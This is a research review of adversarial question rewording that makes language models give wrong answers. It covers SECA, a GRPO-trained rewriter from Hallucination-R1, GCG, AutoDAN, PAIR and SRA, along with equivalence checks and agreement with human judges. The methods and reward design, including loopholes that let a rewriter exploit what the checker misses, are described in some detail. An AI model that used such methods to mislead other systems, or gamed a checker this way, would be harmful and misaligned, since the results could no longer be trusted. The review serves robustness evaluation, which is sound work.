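- FRESHPROMPT adds results from a Google search.

TruthX and ICD need white-box access, so they could only run on the open models. Each cell shows the average hallucination score for the original questions and then for the rewritten ones:

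| Defense | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 → 6.09 | 2.94 → 4.78 | 2.45 → 4.13 |
| TruthX | 3.35 → 4.17 | – | – |
| ICD | 3.20 → 4.59 | – | – |
| Multi-agent debate | 3.99 → 6.00 | 2.83 → 4.46 | 2.47 → 3.38 |
| HonestLLM | 3.02 → 3.95 | 1.84 → 3.36 | 2.16 → 3.31 |
| FRESHPROMPT | 4.17 → 5.78 | 2.92 → 4.80 | 2.00 → 3.40 |

Rewriting raised the score in every cell, but Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the defenses fail is too harsh on some of them. With HonestLLM, Llama-2 scored 3.95 on the rewritten questions, almost the same as its 3.89 on the originals without a defense. TruthX came close to that on the same model, with some loss of fluency. On Gemini, all three defenses removed a large part of the increase. However, debate did almost nothing for Llama-2, and search results did nothing for GPT-4o. On a fourth model, Vicuna-7B, ICD slightly worsened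 the score on the rewritten questions, from 5.52 to 5.86.

An average score can't be converted into a flip rate. A rise of 1.84 points could mean that a fifth of the answers went from fully right to fully wrong, or that most answers became a little less accurate. The scores also depend on the grader. In a sample of GPT-4o's answers, those to the original questions scored 5.60 with human graders and 2.40 with the automatic grader. Answers to the rewritten questions were worse under both, but the score rose by 2.00 points with human graders and 3.15 with the automatic one.

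Wang and colleagues did report accuracy in a smaller test, where human graders marked 91.67% of GPT-4o's answers to the original questions as correct. When they applied one pair of guidelines at a time, accuracy fell to 75% with harder syntax, 83.33% with unusual forms and 66.67% with less concrete wording. All four figures are multiples of one twelfth, so the sample may have been as small as 12 questions.

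The method doesn't check whether a rewritten question is equivalent to the original. It measures meaning only by embedding similarity, which averaged 0.66 between original questions and their rewrites, compared with 0.07 between random pairs of questions. The rewrites therefore generally stayed on topic, but they weren't necessarily equivalent to the originals.

The published rewordings range from faithful to unrelated. One original question asks how long to wait between eating and swimming. The reworded version asks for "the advisable duration to elapse between the consumption of a meal" and swimming, which is clumsy but means the same thing. In another example, "What is the best medicine?" becomes "Could it be that the most effective remedy is yet to be discovered?" This is a yes-or-no question about the future of medicine, and a good answer to it would look wrong when compared with the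 original answer key.

A third example pairs a question about what type of person can die many times with one about giving a gentleman "a sufficient length of twine". The second is presumably a rewording of a different question, about giving a man enough rope, and was paired with the wrong original. It would be a poor rewording even of the right original, because "enough rope" comes from a saying about people who bring about their own downfall, and few readers would recognize the saying with "twine" in it. A model that answers literally, by explaining what the man might do with the twine, misses the idiom because the rewording removed it.

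## Training a model to write rewordings that fail

Methods such as SECA have to run a new search for every question. A tester can instead train a rewriter once, using a target model's mistakes as feedback, and then use it to reword new questions without querying the target model. Yu, Wu and colleagues do this for factual questions in *Hallucination-R1*.

Yu and colleagues trained one of their rewriters in about 28 hours on eight GPUs, or 224 GPU-hours. SECA, by Liang and colleagues, uses 8 to 16 GPU-hours per 100 questions, so training a rewriter saves GPU time only after roughly 1,400 to 2,800 questions. The real number is probably higher, because Yu and colleagues used more powerful GPUs.

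### How the training works

The rewriter starts out as Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and the target model during training is another copy of it. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, runs the equivalence check and grades the target's answers. The training questions are about 7,000 SimpleQuestions items that the target originally answered correctly.

The prompt tells the rewriter to expose weaknesses in the target while strictly preserving the question's meaning. It suggests techniques such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. The rewriter writes its plan before the rewording.

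The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The rewriter produces a group of rewordings of one question, and each receives a reward r. The program then computes each rewording's advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes rewordings with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty limits how far the rewriter's probabilities can move from those of a reference model.

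The reward has three parts. E is 1 if the rewording passes the equivalence check and 0 if it fails. D, from 0 to 1, measures how much the rewording differs from the others in its group. H, which is 0, 1 or 2, measures how far the target's answer is from the answer key. The two stages of training combine them differently:

Stage 1 reward = E + D

Stage 2 reward = E + D + H if E = 1 and H > 0, and otherwise 0

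To compute D, the program compares the word sequences and embeddings of the n rewordings that passed the check. It ranks them from most similar to the rest (rank 0) to least similar (rank n − 1), then divides each rank by n − 1 to get D. A rewording that failed the check gets no credit for being different.

H is 0 if the answer matches the key and 2 if it is plainly wrong. It is 1 for a partial match, where one answer is a broader category or a shortened form of the other.

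Here is an invented group of five rewordings of "Where was Marie Curie born?", with "Warsaw" as the answer key. Each of the last two columns gives a reward, with the advantage in parentheses.

| Rewording | Target's answer | E | D | H | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Marie Curie come into the world? | Warsaw | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 (+1.2) | 0 (−1.1) |
| In what location did the birth of Marie Curie occur? | Paris | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.67 (+0.7) | 3.67 (+1.2) |
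| Marie Curie's birth took place where? | Paris | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 1.33 (+0.2) | 3.33 (+1.0) |
| What was Marie Curie's place of birth? | Poland | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 (−0.3) | 2.00 (+0.1) |
| Where did Marie Curie work? | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 (−1.7) | 0 (−1.1) |

In stage 2, the mean reward is 1.80 and the standard deviation is 1.57, so the second rewording has an advantage of (3.67 − 1.80) / 1.57, or about 1.2.

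The first rewording gets the highest reward in stage 1 but zero in stage 2, because the target still answers correctly. The last one, which asks a different question, also gets zero in stage 2. If all five rewordings got zero, their rewards would equal the group's mean, and the rewriter would learn nothing from that question. Yu and colleagues begin with stage 1 because an untrained rewriter fails the equivalence check so often that useful feedback from the target would be rare.

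The reward also has some loopholes. "Poland" is a true answer to the original question, yet the rewording that led to it earns 2.00, so the rewriter can earn reward by eliciting vaguer answers as well as wrong ones. D compares rewordings only with each other, so a near-copy of the original question can score well if the rest of the group uses different phrasing.

A more serious loophole is that the rewriter can be rewarded for changes of meaning that the equivalence check misses. If DeepSeek-V3 had wrongly accepted "Where did Marie Curie work?", the answer "Paris" would have earned at least 3. Over thousands of questions, the rewriter could learn which changes the check tends to miss. There is little sign that this happened on a large scale, since people who read a sample of the rewordings accepted almost as many as DeepSeek-V3 did.

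During stage 1, which used 1,536 training samples, the average reward rose from about 0.4 to over 1.2. In stage 2 it leveled off at around 2.5. Since the maximum reward per rewording is 4, over 60% of the rewordings must have led to an answer that did not fully match the key. On new questions from SimpleQuestions, the trained rewriter flipped only 40% of the same target's correct answers on the first attempt. Partial matches may explain some of the gap, and the rewriter may also have adapted to its training questions.

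### Flip rates by target model

Yu and colleagues tested the trained 3B rewriter on eight target models and three question sets. Each table cell gives the single-attempt flip rate, then the worst-of-5 flip rate. Rejected rewordings count as no flip.

| Target model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (used in training) | 40.1%, 86.7% | 37.6%, 82.2% | 48.0%, 87.0% |
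| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8%, 73.7% | 37.3%, 81.5% | 45.5%, 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6%, 71.2% | 38.1%, 81.9% | 48.4%, 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9%, 75.7% | 44.6%, 90.3% | 49.8%, 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8%, 71.1% | 36.5%, 80.9% | 55.1%, 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8%, 51.4% | 46.3%, 60.8% | 41.7%, 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1%, 50.3% | 49.8%, 65.4% | 41.9%, 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9%, 26.0% | 8.3%, 17.6% | 6.2%, 14.6% |

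GPT-5 was much steadier than the other models, but rewording still flipped about a quarter of its originally correct SimpleQuestions answers within five attempts. Answers from the 32B version of Qwen2.5 flipped about as often as those from the 7B version on every question set.

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B had similar single-attempt flip rates on SimpleQuestions, but their worst-of-5 rates were 22 points apart. If all five attempts worked equally well on average, a DeepSeek-V3 answer that flipped at all did so under nearly four of the five rewordings, compared with two or three for Qwen2.5-7B. When a model gets almost every rewording wrong, it may have guessed the original correct answer or seen that exact question in training.

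A smaller rewriter, trained in the same way from Qwen2.5-1.5B, usually flipped fewer answers. On SimpleQuestions, it flipped 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers in one attempt and 66% within five. On the same dataset, it did almost as well as the 3B rewriter against GPT-5, flipping 9.8% of correct answers in one attempt and 25.3% within five.

In training, the 3B rewriter received feedback only on Qwen2.5-3B's answers to SimpleQuestions, but its single-attempt flip rates on that set were nearly as high for every other target except GPT-5. The worst-of-5 rates differed more, at 86.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and between 71% and 76% for the other Qwen models and Llama.

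A high flip rate on a new target shows that the rewriter's training transferred only if it exceeds the rate for an untrained rewriter. On TruthfulQA, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B flipped 34.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers with one attempt, and the trained version flipped 55.1%. This 21-point gain is larger than the 15-point gain against the training target, so the benefits of training carried over to a model from another family.

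Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) found similar transfer in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite English text so that translation systems would handle it badly, and scored the translations from 0 to 1 with a program that estimates quality. Translations of the original texts by the system NLLB scored 0.63. A rewriter trained against NLLB lowered this score to 0.54, and one trained against a different system, Helsinki, lowered it to 0.55. Training against both systems lowered it most, to 0.51. Yu and colleagues trained against only one model, so a mixture of targets might have produced a stronger rewriter.

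### What training added beyond a good prompt

Yu and colleagues also gave their prompt to models they had not trained for the task, including some much larger than the trained rewriter. The fullest comparison covers the 323 TruthfulQA questions that the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, originally answered correctly. The fourth column shows the single-attempt flip rate divided by the pass rate.

| Rewriter | Passed the check | Single-attempt flip rate | Flips per valid rewording (estimate) | Worst-of-5 flip rate |
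|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 64.7% | 30.3% | 47% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 77.3% | 38.4% | 50% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 93.2% | 41.8% | 45% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 97.7% | 50.8% | 52% | 84.5% |
| Trained 3B, stage 1 only | 80.4% | 38.7% | 48% | 75.9% |
| Trained 3B, both stages | 87.5% | 45.5% | 52% | 85.8% |

On one attempt, DeepSeek-V3 flipped 50.8% of answers with no training for the task, while the trained rewriter flipped 45.5%. The two models' valid rewordings were equally effective, but more of DeepSeek-V3's rewordings passed the validity check.

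The per-rewording figures are approximate because the pass rates come from all 790 TruthfulQA questions, and rewriters may do better or worse on the 323 that the target answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3 also judged its own rewordings and may have been lenient with them. The paper gives DeepSeek-V3's pass rate as 96.4% elsewhere, but using that figure would change the estimate by less than a point.

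All six estimates lie between 45% and 52%, and with only 323 questions, chance could explain differences of that size. Training therefore helped against this target mainly because the rewordings preserved the meaning more often. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation shows a larger increase in the rate per valid rewording, from about 53% before training to 63% after.

Training may also have made repeated attempts more productive. The trained rewriter was five points behind DeepSeek-V3 on one attempt, but after five attempts it had flipped 277 answers to DeepSeek-V3's 273. Its rewordings were also more varied. On the paper's diversity measure, which has a maximum of 1, 80% scored above 0.9, compared with 55% of DeepSeek-V3's. The variety may have helped, but a lead of four questions is too small to show that it did.

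In the translation task, the best trained rewriter of Zogaj and colleagues lowered the quality score from 0.63 to 0.48, averaged over the two translation systems, while the same model, prompted but not trained, left it at 0.64. However, their reward required only an embedding similarity of at least 0.70 to the original text, not exactly the same meaning, which leaves much more freedom than rewording a factual question does.

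They also found that training can go on too long. After 2,000 steps the rewriter still wrote varied text, but by step 3,500 it produced "high high" 1,965 times across the benchmark. They had to monitor grammar, naturalness and repeated phrases to choose a version from before this collapse, because choosing by reward alone would have favored more damaging but repetitive text.

Prompting DeepSeek-V3 directly looks like the better choice for a tester who has access to it, unless the number of questions is very large. Training a 3B rewriter still requires a capable model to judge every rewording. Once trained, the rewriter takes less compute to run, which matters for producing rewordings in bulk, for instance as training data to make other models more consistent.

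This comparison covers only one target model and one small question set. Every rewriter had the same prompt to look for weaknesses, and none was told simply to rephrase the question, so the results don't show how many of the answers would have flipped under ordinary rewordings.

### Chance, grading and lucky answers

Yu and colleagues report neither a control that repeats the unchanged question nor a test of trivial edits. The missing control matters little for models that ran with sampling turned off, but GPT-5 may not have allowed that. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. If the same restriction applied in this test, GPT-5's answers could vary without any rewording. A model that answers each unchanged question correctly 95% of the time would fail on 23% of them at least once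 in five tries, close to GPT-5's worst-of-5 rate of 26.0% on SimpleQuestions. GPT-5 may be more consistent than that, in which case rewording caused more of the failures.

The PopQA rates also depend on exact matching. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PopQA, counts an answer as correct if any part of it exactly matches a listed answer. *Hallucination-R1* specifies only "EM Match". If that means the whole answer must match a listed answer, some of its PopQA flips may be differences in format.

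Some of the failures aren't flips under the definition used here. In one published case, the target answered the original question correctly with "Spanish" but answered "unknown" to the rewording. Yu and colleagues don't report how many failures were of this kind, although the prompt's instruction to give only a final answer probably discouraged long refusals.

Small models also answered few questions correctly, and some of those answers may have been guesses. Qwen3-4B answered only 8.4% of PopQA correctly, or 1,194 questions, and 90.3% of these answers flipped within five attempts. GPT-5 answered 69.5% correctly, and 17.6% of those flipped within five attempts. Mallen and colleagues found that models can guess some PopQA answers from surface clues, such as a nationality from a person's name, and often fall back on a common answer, such as red for a color. Such guesses probably make up a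 larger share of a weak model's correct answers than of GPT-5's, which would exaggerate the difference between their flip rates.

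## Checking that the meaning was kept

A wrong answer counts as a flip only if the reworded question means the same as the original. If the equivalence check passes many rewordings with a different meaning, the flip rate partly measures how often the rewriter changed the meaning.

### Four kinds of check and what each lets through

The cheapest check compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. For two questions with embeddings a and b, it computes the cosine of the angle between them:

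similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers, is 1 if both lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The tester accepts a rewording that scores above a threshold, such as 0.8. However, embeddings mostly reflect topic and phrasing. Liang and colleagues argue that similarity is the wrong test, using the equations 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p, which look almost the same but have different solutions.

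Sharma and colleagues measured how well a similarity threshold filters out rewordings that change a question's meaning. They ran a version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient that swaps words in the question, and allowed only swaps that kept similarity above the threshold. A language model then judged the successful attacks more strictly. It rejected 85% to 100% of them at thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95. At 0.99, it still rejected 75% for one target model and 80% for the other. Each setting covered only about 12 to 15 questions, but the results were similar for both models.

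Entailment is a stricter test. One question entails another if every full answer to the first also determines the answer to the second. "Where was Marie Curie born?" entails "In which country was Marie Curie born?", because "Warsaw" determines the country. The second question doesn't entail the first, because "Poland" doesn't determine the city. Requiring entailment in both directions therefore catches a rewording that asks for less detail.

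A check for mutual entailment can still accept two questions with different correct answers. Given 24 = 2p, for example, "What is p?" and "What is the value of 2p?" entail each other, because anyone who knows that p is 12 can work out that 2p is 24, and the reverse. Sharma and colleagues rule out a similar case by instructing the judge to treat a question about percentage shares and one about ratios as different.

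A language model can check a rewording against a list of criteria. Liang and colleagues give their model the original question, the rewording, the answer options and the correct answer, and it accepts the rewording only if all five of their conditions hold. Supplying the correct answer makes the task easier, but the checker may then miss an ambiguity because it can tell which reading leads to the right answer. The target model has to choose a reading without that help.

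Two of the attacks that Sharma and colleagues print show changes in meaning that such a judge can miss. "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" became "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?", which adds a condition. The other attack replaced the total number of shares with the "total number per share of common stock", whose meaning is unclear. The target models replied that they were unable to answer.

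People make mistakes too, especially outside their own field. Someone who knows little physics might accept "What is the SI unit of weight?" as a rewording of "What is the SI unit of mass?", although weight is measured in newtons and mass in kilograms.

### How the automatic checks compare with people

Three measures describe how well a checker matches a human judge:

- *Precision* is the share of the rewordings the checker accepted that the person also accepted.
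- *Recall* is the share of the rewordings the person accepted that the checker also accepted.
- *Kappa* (κ) is the agreement between them beyond what chance would produce.

Liang and colleagues compared their checker with two annotators, who could look things up online. Their published figures fit a sample of 52 pairs of questions, with these counts:

| | Both accepted | Only the checker accepted | Only the person accepted | Both rejected |
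|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 24 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Annotator B | 21 | 10 | 0 | 21 |

The checker accepted 31 pairs. Annotator A agreed with 24 of them, for a precision of 0.77, and annotator B agreed with 21, for a precision of 0.68. Recall was 1.00 against both. Low precision does more damage than low recall, because it lets false flips into the results rather than just discarding good rewordings. With only 31 accepted pairs, both precision figures have a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way.

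The formula for kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The checker and annotator A agreed on 45 of the 52 pairs, or 87%. If each had accepted as many pairs as before but chosen them at random, they would have agreed on about 49%. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.73 using the unrounded figures. Kappa between the checker and annotator B is 0.63.

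Sharma and colleagues compared their language-model judge with two people on 150 examples. Measured against the first person, the judge had a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.68. Against the second, it had 0.89, 0.81 and 0.64. The two people's kappa with each other was 0.63, so the judge agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Some of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguity in what counts as "the same question", which a better model would not remove.

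Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every pair is equivalent. Romanou and colleagues' judge found only five failures among 2,400 altered prompts, and they warn that chance-corrected measures such as kappa are unstable when verdicts are this lopsided. Suppose two judges each reject two pairs out of 100 but never the same ones. They agree on 96% of the pairs, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, since a checker that accepted every pair would agree with either judge 98% of the time.

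In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues report raw agreement of 92% to 98%, depending on the question set, between the automatic check and five annotators who judged about 1,250 pairs. In the automatic check, GPT-4.1-mini judged rewordings it had written itself, and a small entailment model served as a second filter. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to accept each rewording, agreement on the mathematics problems in GSM8K rose from 92.4% to 97.7%.

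They conclude that the stricter check leaves their findings intact, which holds well for weak models but less well for strong ones. On GSM8K, the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade across versions fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For LLaMA-3 8B, it only fell from 13.7% to 13.1%. The stricter check also left slightly fewer rewordings per question, which may explain part of the change. Even so, bad rewordings seem to have caused a larger share of the apparent instability in the two GPT models than in LLaMA-3 8B.

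In a later study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4.1-mini as the rewriter but used different models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, as judges, along with the entailment filter. People's verdicts matched those of this automated check on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs. The researchers point out that these figures measure agreement between people and the automated check, not among the people.

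Rewording still affected correctness under this check. At temperature 0.7, two Qwen-3 8B answers to the same TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. However, these rewordings were not selected for making a model fail, so the high agreement may not hold for rewordings that a search selects for that purpose.

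*Hallucination-R1* covers rewordings written to cause failures. Graduate students judged whether rewordings of 100 TruthfulQA questions kept the original meaning. At least three students judged each pair of original and reworded questions, and the majority decided. The students accepted 83% of single rewordings. DeepSeek-V3, the main judge, accepted 87% on the full set, and two other language models accepted 84% and 86%.

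These rates are similar, but people and judges may have accepted different rewordings. If the sample is typical, DeepSeek-V3's precision could be anywhere from 81%, if it accepted everything that people rejected, to 95%, if it accepted everything that people accepted.

### Correcting a flip rate for checking errors

Suppose a tester rewords 100 correctly answered questions once each. The checker accepts all 100 rewordings, and the model gets 40 of them wrong, so the reported flip rate is 40%. The checker's precision is 0.7, which means that 30 of the rewordings ask a different question. The corrected rate depends on where those 30 are:

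| Position of the 30 bad rewordings | Real flips | Share of all 100 questions | Share of the 70 valid rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, with 12 among the 40 failures | 28 | 28% | 40% |
| Gathered among the flips, with all 30 among the 40 failures | 10 | 10% | 14% |

The corrected flip rate is F × q, where F is the reported rate and q is the checker's precision *among the flips*. Here q is 0.7 if the errors are spread evenly and 0.25 if they are concentrated among the flips. Published precision figures usually cover a mixture of rewordings, so q can't be determined from them. If the reported flip rate is 30% or less, every flip could be a checking error even when the checker's overall precision is 0.7.

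The checker's errors tend to be concentrated among the flips, because the grader almost always marks the model wrong when a rewording has changed the correct answer. Suppose 5% of accepted rewordings have changed the correct answer, and the grader marks the model wrong on 90% of these but on only 5% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 accepted rewordings, 45 bad ones and about 48 valid ones produce failures. The checker's precision is therefore 95% overall but only about 51% among the failures.

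Searches and trained rewriters make checking errors a bigger problem because they select for rewordings that the target model gets wrong. The word-swapping attack tested by Sharma and colleagues is an extreme case, since the similarity threshold had wrongly accepted most of the rewordings it found. Strong target models are affected most. They rarely fail on valid rewordings, so checking errors make up a larger share of their failures.

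*Hallucination-R1* reports that its trained rewriter, in a single attempt per question, flipped 45.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers on TruthfulQA and 6.2% of GPT-5's. People rejected 17% of the sampled rewordings. In the worst case, DeepSeek-V3 accepted all the rewordings that people rejected, and every one of them produced a failure. About 28% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers would still have flipped, but possibly none of GPT-5's. This worst case is unlikely, and the 17% has a margin of error of about seven points, but the finding for Qwen2.5-7B is clearly much more secure than the one for GPT-5.

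SECA's result is more vulnerable to rewordings that change the meaning. On Qwen-2.5-7B, SECA raised the share of questions with at least one failure in 30 tries from 10% to 37%. At the precision measured against the two annotators, 23 or 32 of every 100 accepted rewordings are bad, depending on the annotator. If the bad rewordings were concentrated among the failures, they could account for most or all of the 27-point increase. Nobody has published human verdicts on only the rewordings that caused failures, so the share of bad ones among them is unknown.

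The equivalence error of zero that Liang and colleagues report for SECA doesn't show that the rewordings kept the original meaning. They define the error as |E − 1|, where E is the output of the same checker that screened the rewordings, so every rewording that passed the screen has an error of zero. The score would be the same if the checker accepted every rewording.

### Rewordings that are equivalent but hard to follow

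Some rewordings keep a question's meaning but make it hard to understand. In an invented example, "Where was Marie Curie born?" becomes "In what city did it not fail to come about that she whom the world would know as Marie Curie first drew breath?" The answer is still Warsaw, and the reworded question would pass every check described above.

Several methods encourage this style, including the prompt in *Hallucination-R1*. One attack that Sharma and colleagues adapted prompts the rewriter to introduce ambiguity, while a separate judge penalizes any change of meaning. Liang and colleagues found that SECA's rewordings were generally longer than the originals and used more varied words, which they suggest may obscure the question's meaning.

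A paraphrase can also introduce subtler ambiguity. Sharma and colleagues used one document about the Allgemeine Grainstore, a former granary in the German city of Duisburg. When asked for the building's original purpose, Gemma 3 1B correctly answered that it was a granary. When asked for "the initial intent behind the creation" of the building, it answered that the aim was to transform the technology of concrete silo construction. This answer is wrong, because the document mentions that transformation as a result of the project, not its aim. But the new wording makes it easier to read the question as being about the builders' ambitions rather than the building's use.

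One can argue that failing such questions is the model's fault, because a careful reader would still find the meaning. Real users also write awkward questions. Faghih and colleagues note that phrasing varies with language proficiency, cultural background and dialect, so a model that depends on tidy English serves some users worse than others.

A badly written question tests reading as much as knowledge. Someone who knows where Curie was born might misread a double negative. If a rewording has two reasonable readings, the best reply may be to ask which one the user means, but a grader looking for "Warsaw" would mark it wrong.

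Researchers can settle individual cases by giving the rewording to people who haven't seen the original. If they can answer it as easily as other people answer the original, the model is at fault. If many of them misread it, the rewording is at least partly at fault. Asking people whether the two questions mean the same thing doesn't test this, because reading the clear version helps them understand the obscure one.

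### A procedure that would convince a sceptic

No study described here combines all of these steps, but each is feasible:

1. Use different models to write the rewordings, to screen them during the search and to judge the final ones. The final judge should have no influence on the search or on any training reward.
2. Have at least three people who know the subject read the flips themselves, or a random sample if there are too many. In *Hallucination-R1*, the single-attempt test on Qwen2.5-7B and TruthfulQA produced 147 flips, few enough to read every one.
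3. Mix in rewordings that the model answered correctly and some deliberately changed questions, such as 24 = 3p, without telling the readers which are which. This shows whether they are paying attention and keeps them from judging a rewording by its effect on the model.
4. Ask each reader to answer the rewording, with reference works if needed, before seeing the original. Only then should they judge whether the two questions are equivalent.
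5. Recompute the flip rate twice, once with the flips that a majority accepted and once with those that everyone accepted. Publish both rates, the verdicts and the agreement among the readers.

If a language model has to judge the remaining flips, the tester should first show that the model can stand in for a person. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) describes a test for this by Calderon and colleagues, which needs at least three people to judge the same items independently. The test sets each person aside in turn and compares how closely that person and the model match the others. The model passes if it does better than more than half of the people. The items should be flips, because a judge can do well on ordinary rewordings and still misjudge those that a search has selected.

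## Templates and word swaps compared with model-written rewordings

The flip rates in the previous sections come from different questions, target models and numbers of attempts, so they can't show which kind of rewording causes more failures. A few studies have used both kinds in one experiment, but their results conflict, partly because none tested the two kinds under equal conditions.

### Facts written out by template or by model

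In *SelfPrompt*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on facts from three databases: T-REx (general knowledge), UMLS (medicine) and WikiBio (biology). Their program left a third of the facts intact and put an error into the rest. For example, (Alan Turing, field of work, logic) could become (Alan Turing, field of work, opera), which has a wrong entity, or (Alan Turing, position played on team, logic), which has a wrong relation. The target model read each fact as a sentence and had to label it as true, an entity error or a relation error, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

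The original sentence came from either a template or the target model. In both cases, the target model wrote the adversarial version, so the experiment compares two kinds of original sentence. It doesn't show whether templates or models produce more harmful rewordings.

On T-REx, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 58.9% when a template had written the originals, and from 64.6% to 57.4% when the model had. These are the average falls across all eight models, in percentage points:

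| Database | Template originals | Model-written originals | Models that fell further with model-written originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 3.2 | 5.8 | 8 of 8 |
| UMLS | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2 of 8, with one tie |
| WikiBio | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4 of 8 |

The pattern on T-REx is consistent but weak. For two of the eight models, the drops differ by only 0.2 points, and with 1,000 sentences per test, even Gemma2-9B's difference of 3.9 points could be due to chance. When Pei and colleagues added five sample rewordings to the prompt, seven of the eight models still had larger drops with model-written originals. The pattern does not appear in the other two databases.

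Many of the correct labels were probably guesses. If Gemma2-9B guessed whenever it didn't know, about 19 of its 62 percentage points on T-REx came from luck. Llama-3.1-8B labeled only 30.2% of the template sentences correctly, which is slightly below chance, so rewording them could hardly lower its accuracy.

The instructions also encouraged changes of meaning. They required the model to preserve the sentence's meaning but make it fall under a different label, and the easiest way to get a different label is to change the fact. The only safeguard was a threshold on embedding similarity, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.90.

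Pei and colleagues combined the two accuracies into one robustness score:

R = sin(π/2 × A × (1 − O^1.7 / 1.7))

Here O is the accuracy on the original sentences and A the accuracy on the adversarial ones. A high O lowers the score, so a flawless model, with O and A both equal to 1, scores lower (0.603) than a model that gets 60% right both times (0.652). On T-REx with template originals, Gemma2-9B scored 0.631 and the smaller Gemma2-2B scored 0.620, even though Gemma2-9B lost 3.3 points of accuracy and Gemma2-2B only 1.9. Pei and colleagues cite such scores as evidence that larger models are more robust and that the score works.

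*SelfPrompt* is now mostly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced all eight of those it tested.

### Word swaps and model-written rewordings with a supplied document

Sharma and colleagues compared the rewordings themselves. In their tests, the target model answers from a supplied document, as a chatbot does after its software looks up relevant pages. Only the question changes. An attack succeeds if the rewording passes the equivalence check and the model's answer is faithful to the document for the original question but not for the rewording. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, judged both faithfulness and equivalence.

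The questions came from three sets. FailSafeQA uses long financial filings, ANAH-v2 uses short passages on many subjects, and FaithEval uses passages that are deliberately false. Sharma and colleagues give the sample size as 100 per set, but most of the printed percentages are multiples of two, which suggests the actual size was about 50. At that size, a single success rate could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points.

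They adapted five methods:

- AutoDAN replaces words with synonyms and keeps changes that make the reply "Unable to answer" more likely.
- Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) also swaps words to make that reply more likely, but uses the model's weights to choose the swaps.
- PAIR has a language model reword the question, read a judge's score of the resulting answer and try again.
- SECA, the search method of Liang and colleagues, also has a language model write the rewordings.
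- SRA leaves the question intact and adds up to three tokens at the end, so it isn't a rewording method.

These are the average success rates on five open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters:

| Question set | AutoDAN (synonyms) | GCG (word swaps) | PAIR (model-written) | SECA (model-written) | SRA (added tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FailSafeQA | 1% | 10% | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| ANAH-v2 | under 1% | 3% | 16% | 23% | 30% |
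| FaithEval | 6% | 19% | 31% | 49% | 65% |

For individual models, synonym replacement succeeded on 0% to 11% of questions, GCG's word swaps on 0% to 27%, and model-written rewordings on 4% to 61%. SECA beat both word-swapping methods in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but PAIR did slightly worse than GCG in three.

GCG did worse even though it used the model's weights and could try 64 candidates at each of 100 steps. PAIR had access only to the model's answers and wrote at most 50 rewordings per question, while SECA could write up to 300.

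The equivalence check explains much more of the difference. PAIR and SECA used a language model to check equivalence during the search, so they could discard a rewording that changed the question's meaning and try another. GCG and AutoDAN used only embedding similarity during the search, and their invalid successes were rejected at the end. Even at the strictest similarity threshold, GCG made two small models fail on at least 80% of questions, but mostly by changing the question. GCG might have scored higher if it had been able to continue after each rejection.

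The swapped questions also read less naturally. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower values usually mean more natural text. For Llama 3.1 8B on FailSafeQA, perplexity averaged 400 for GCG and 233 for AutoDAN, compared with about 71 for PAIR and 72 for SECA.

SRA beat SECA in 12 of the 15 combinations, so the small models tested often fail without any change of wording. In one case, SRA added the letter "A" to a question about the initial suspected cause of a 2017 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea. Llama 3.2 1B had correctly named the Yangsan Fault. With the extra letter, it wrote a list of options as if for a multiple-choice test and picked a wrong one. However, SRA searches for endings that cause errors, so it is a harsher test than a random trivial edit.

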